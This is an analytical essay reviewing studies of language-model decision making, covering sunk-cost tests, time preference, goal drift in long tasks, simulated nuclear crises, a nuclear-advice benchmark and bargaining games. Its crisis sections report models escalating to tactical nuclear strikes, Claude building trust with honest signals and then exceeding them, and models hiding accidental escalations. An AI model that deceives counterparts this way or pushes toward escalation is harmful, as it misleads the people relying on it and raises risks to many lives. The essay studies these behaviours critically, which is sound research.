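To know when to stop, an agent must be able to tell a failing project from a sound one. Kaddour and colleagues also collected the models' estimates of their chance of success partway through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at the three-quarter point, and the other two models also became less confident. But the fall in Claude's confidence was a poor guide to the result. It averaged 46 percentage points on attempts that succeeded and 38 on those that failed. An agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that were going to succeed.

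People often make the opposite mistake and continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, since money that can't be recovered should not affect the next decision. Suppose a firm has spent $9 million on a product that needs another $2 million to finish and will bring in $1 million. The firm should stop, because continuing would lose a further $1 million.

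Tests have given mixed results on whether models share the human sunk-cost error. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B written scenarios about whether to continue a project. Past spending raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but it had no such effect on the model. Naming the experiment in the prompt or replacing the textbook story with an invented one made no difference, so the model was not simply recalling the textbook answer. Bose also cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects. But *CogBias* cites earlier tests by Malberg and colleagues as evidence that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

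Written scenarios also leave out much of what keeps people in failing projects. The proposed causes listed in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) include feeling responsible for the original decision and believing that the project is nearly complete. A model reading about a stranger's investment has made no decision to defend. A better test would let an agent work on a project for hours until the project started to fail, then compare its decision on whether to continue with that of a fresh agent given the same files. If the first agent continued more often, its own past effort would be the likely reason.

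### Larger stakes and longer tasks

An agent planning for the long term should also respond to how much is at stake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later sum 62.5 per cent of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or $500,000. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81 to 100 per cent. Most models' choices hardly changed. This is weak evidence of insensitivity to scale, because many models already chose the same option almost every time, and a model that already prefers $100,000 to $20,000 has little room to respond to $500,000. It is also little evidence of how models respond to stakes such as lives, where people's concern grows least as the number at stake rises.

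The same experiment tested whether models take account of a deadline. If only results within one to five years count, the payment in ten years is worthless and the model should take the $20,000. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always did. The version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers studied most closely took whichever option was presented first. The researchers suspect that the Claude models only followed a simple rule, choosing the early payment for every deadline under ten years. That rule gives the right answer for these two options, so the test can't show whether the models could handle a more complicated schedule.

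Long tasks also require an agent to remember its goal. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it became longer. An agent that had been buying one kind of share might therefore keep buying it after the reason had gone, because it was imitating its own record, and this would look like the sunk-cost fallacy.

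Simulated businesses combine many of these demands. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a single run can involve more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some then got stuck in irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. The failures did not coincide with the agent's working memory filling up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause. They also had little to do with how the models valued the future. The individual decisions were easy, but the agent had to make hundreds of them without losing track. These models are several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents.

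## How models behave in crises and negotiations

In an international crisis, leaders must judge what a rival intends and decide how hard to press. If human biases favour confrontation, as Kahneman and Renshon argue, an adviser without them might help keep the peace. But rational rivals can also fight, so better judgement may not be enough to prevent conflict. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises and in simple bargaining games.

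### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three models now have successors.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with a tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models were shown only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The nuclear levels began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Any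 action at these levels had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew that the escalation was accidental.

In the study, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21. The exception was apparently GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signals, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* refers to strikes.

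Each model's own rate was lower. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Leaving out last turns, only 28 of about 650 actions were at or above the level of a tactical strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less severe choices.

### Misread rivals and undisclosed accidents

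The table shows how well each model forecast its rival's actions and how often it won, excluding games that models played against themselves. A positive average difference means rivals went further than the model expected.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of forecast error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average difference from forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
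| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was too trusting on average and Gemini too suspicious, so the models did not share a hawkish bias in their forecasts. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and had almost no average bias, yet Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in more of its games than either of the other models. Accurate forecasts helped it exploit its rivals. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At higher levels, it went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control and missed the possibility that Claude was doing it deliberately.

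Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider disclosing their own accidents, but no model told its rival that an escalation was unintended. Rivals took the accidents as deliberate and blamed them on the other model's character, which Payne calls the fundamental attribution error.

Whether the models were wrong to suspect deliberate escalation depends on how often a rival escalates on purpose. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an accident. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signals in 10 per cent of the remaining cases, then about half of the actions that exceed its signals are accidents (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53). If it does so in 65 per cent of them, roughly as Claude did at higher levels, only about 15 per cent of such actions are accidents. It was therefore reasonable to suspect Claude, but much less reasonable to rule out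 an accident by GPT-5.2, which seldom exceeded its signals. Payne supports the claim of error with quotations from the models and does not compare their suspicions with the actual odds of an accident.

The models may also have been sensible to stay silent about accidents. A state that had attacked on purpose would gain by calling it an accident, so a rival would have little reason to believe the claim. Some models treated silence as an advantage, because an accident made them look more willing to take risks than they were.

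### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between the two kinds of game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Rivals that had come to predict restraint were unprepared. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

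Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can overcome. The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. The side with more territory at the deadline won, and no later turn allowed retaliation, so a strike on the last turn was like defecting in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and used a tactical weapon, correctly reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

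Both explanations could be right, and the experiment cannot separate them, partly because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios can't be fully separated.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but when one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its own level in response only 25 per cent of the time.

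### Whether the game rewarded escalation

One objection is that the models were playing to win a game that rewarded force. According to *Trigger-Happy AI?*, even chatbots asked about the study blamed its design for the models' ruthlessness. The rules lend this objection considerable support. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear war reduced a side's forces but did not directly lower its score. The strongest nuclear threats also gained their full value only after someone had used a tactical weapon.

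The rules also left out a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, which is what makes peace attractive in the bargaining model of war. A game could end in territorial victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or when time ran out, but not in a settlement. All seven scenarios described failure or retreat as disastrous. In one, backing down would make allies defect, and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence. Under these conditions, a player that never makes a concession may not be biased.

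Payne also defends the study against the objection that its Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. The models kept their distinctive styles whichever country they played, and they differed sharply under the same instructions. These differences also limit the objection about scoring. The rules can explain why escalation was common, but the differences must come from the models themselves. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, for example, both sides could have gained by escalating, yet neither went beyond signalling.

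In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) criticise the conclusions others have drawn from such games, arguing that games between language models show how the models behave but reveal little about how people would. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on this material would have been trained on much less text about how to accept a defeat. The models could plausibly have inherited the tendency to escalate from human text, but no experiment has tested this here by changing the training text, and it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline.

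Another simulated crisis ended more peacefully when the players set their own aims. War on the Rocks describes two runs of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The states avoided war both times. They made nuclear demonstrations in the first run but not in the second, even though the designers had given Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Two runs are too few to show how often models escalate, but they suggest that models do not do so in every crisis.

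### Asking for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, what a state should do in each of 76 crises. The models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. No rival responded, and there was nothing to win. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

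Part of the large difference between these figures and Payne's comes from counting by answer instead of by game. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one strike. The remaining gap between 47 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent could reflect the rewards for escalation, a hostile rival, or differences between the models.

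Describing the stakes as higher had only a modest effect in this test. Adding that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option raised GPT-5.2's rate of choosing nuclear threats or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Which state the model was advising had a larger effect. On average across the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent of those for the United States chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because real states have different nuclear policies, and some answers mentioned these policies.

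The answers were also erratic. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. It gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted a model only once would not see this variation.

### Models and national security experts

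None of these experiments had human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, with 107 national security experts and OpenAI models that are now obsolete. A larger version of the study had 214 experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. A model played the same game by simulating a discussion among a team's members.

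GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first move, they were more cautious than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon select targets. There was no clear pattern in the second move.

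The simulated teams also disagreed too little. Lamparth and colleagues describe the teams' discussions as having a "farcical harmony". The results did not change significantly when the members were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. An AI adviser that simulates debate like this could give a leader false confidence that someone has tested the plan.

Instructions can make a model less warlike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a 14-day game in which Mistral 7B, a small model, played eight countries. Telling the model to write down ways to reduce tension before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its aims against the risks lowered the score by only 28 per cent. Much of the larger drop therefore probably came from stating the goal of reducing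 tension rather than from extra thought.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious adviser, but the experiment had only ten runs of each version and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against a different model. An instruction to reduce tension may work best when both sides follow it.

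### Dividing a sum of money

Bargaining games remove the threat of war and make it easier to say what a self-interested player should do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. In practice, people usually offer around 40 per cent and often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

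In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both roles, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models played for themselves or advised a person, and their opponent was a person or another AI. The table shows averages over all conditions.

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
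| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Llama 3.3's average is misleading because the model gave away about 92 per cent of a $10 sum when playing for itself but only about 20 per cent when advising a person. Four of the models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. People do this too, and it makes sense because a recipient who refuses 10 per cent of $10,000 gives up $1,000. The share GPT-5 mini offered hardly changed with the sum, while Gemma's rose.

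Araujo and Uhlig estimate that all six models earned much less than they could have, and suspect that training for politeness is the cause. Politeness could explain losses from offering too much, but not losses from offering too little. Suppose a proposer is dividing $100 with a person who refuses anything below $25, the limit that Araujo and Uhlig assume. The proposer can keep at most $75. It keeps $38, about half of that, if it offers $62, and gets nothing if it offers $3, because the person refuses.

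GPT-5 mini lost money by offering too little. When it advised a person who was playing another person, it recommended offering about 3 per cent on average, which gave up an estimated 92 per cent of the possible payoff. In one explanation, it reasoned that a rational responder should accept anything above zero. Some models similarly overestimated how logical people would be in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. The exact loss depends on the assumed limit of 25 per cent, since people differ in what they will refuse, but 3 per cent would clearly be a poor offer to make to most people.

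A second experiment tested whether the risk of refusal affects models' offers. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten models' offers in the ultimatum game with their gifts in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. A selfish player should give nothing in the dictator game, while a generous one may give a lot but has no obvious reason to offer less in the ultimatum game.

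Five of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as this reasoning predicts. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to understand the threat of refusal. But some models may have offered less in the ultimatum game because its prompt contained a stronger hint to do so. It explained at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt made a shorter case for giving the minimum.

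The researchers took most of this wording from a 2011 experiment in India, in which people who had read it offered an average of only 19 per cent of the sum. GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent, Opus 4.1 offered 20 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 per cent. These figures don't reliably show how the models would bargain for a client, because every prompt also told the model to respond as if it were human. They show how well each model imitates people, and most imitated them badly. People in the experiment offered a smaller share as the sum grew, but among the models only the old Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a steady decline.

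### Offers on more than one issue

The ultimatum game can't show whether a negotiator misses a deal that is better for both sides, because any accepted offer divides the same total. Testing for fixed-pie bias requires at least two issues that the two sides value differently. Suppose a buyer can earn up to 60 points on delivery and 40 on price, while a seller can earn up to 40 on delivery and 60 on price. Each gets 50 if they meet halfway on both issues, but 60 if the buyer gets its way on delivery and the seller gets its way on price.

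An agent that settles for 50 may mistakenly believe that the other side's interests are opposed to its own, but it may also have failed to ask about them or been afraid to reveal its own. Asking the agent to estimate the other side's priorities before and after the talks would help identify the cause, as similar questions did in Thompson and Hastie's research on people. Araujo and Uhlig found a hint of this belief when some models' explanations called the ultimatum game "zero-sum", even though a refusal leaves both players with nothing. But a model may misuse the term in its explanation without the mistake having affected its offer.

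Testing for anchoring on the first number also requires a different game with counteroffers. The price negotiation studies that Jhang reviews have conflicting results on whether stronger models avoid anchoring. A test can separate anchoring from sensible learning only if the opening number is uninformative. A seller's high opening price may be evidence that the goods are valuable or that the seller has other buyers, and an unbiased agent should take that into account.

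Araujo and Uhlig came close to testing for reactive devaluation when they varied whether the models received offers from a person or an AI. On average, Llama 3.3 would accept a share about 15 percentage points lower from a person than from an AI, while the smaller Llama 3.2 demanded about 13 points more from a person. These results don't show reactive devaluation, because the proposer was always the other player and the prompts described no history of conflict. A closer test would attribute the same detailed proposal to a rival, an ally or a neutral mediator, and tell the model exactly what the proposal was worth to it. The source would then give no further information about the proposal's value, so it would be hard to justify rating the proposal lower when it came from the rival.
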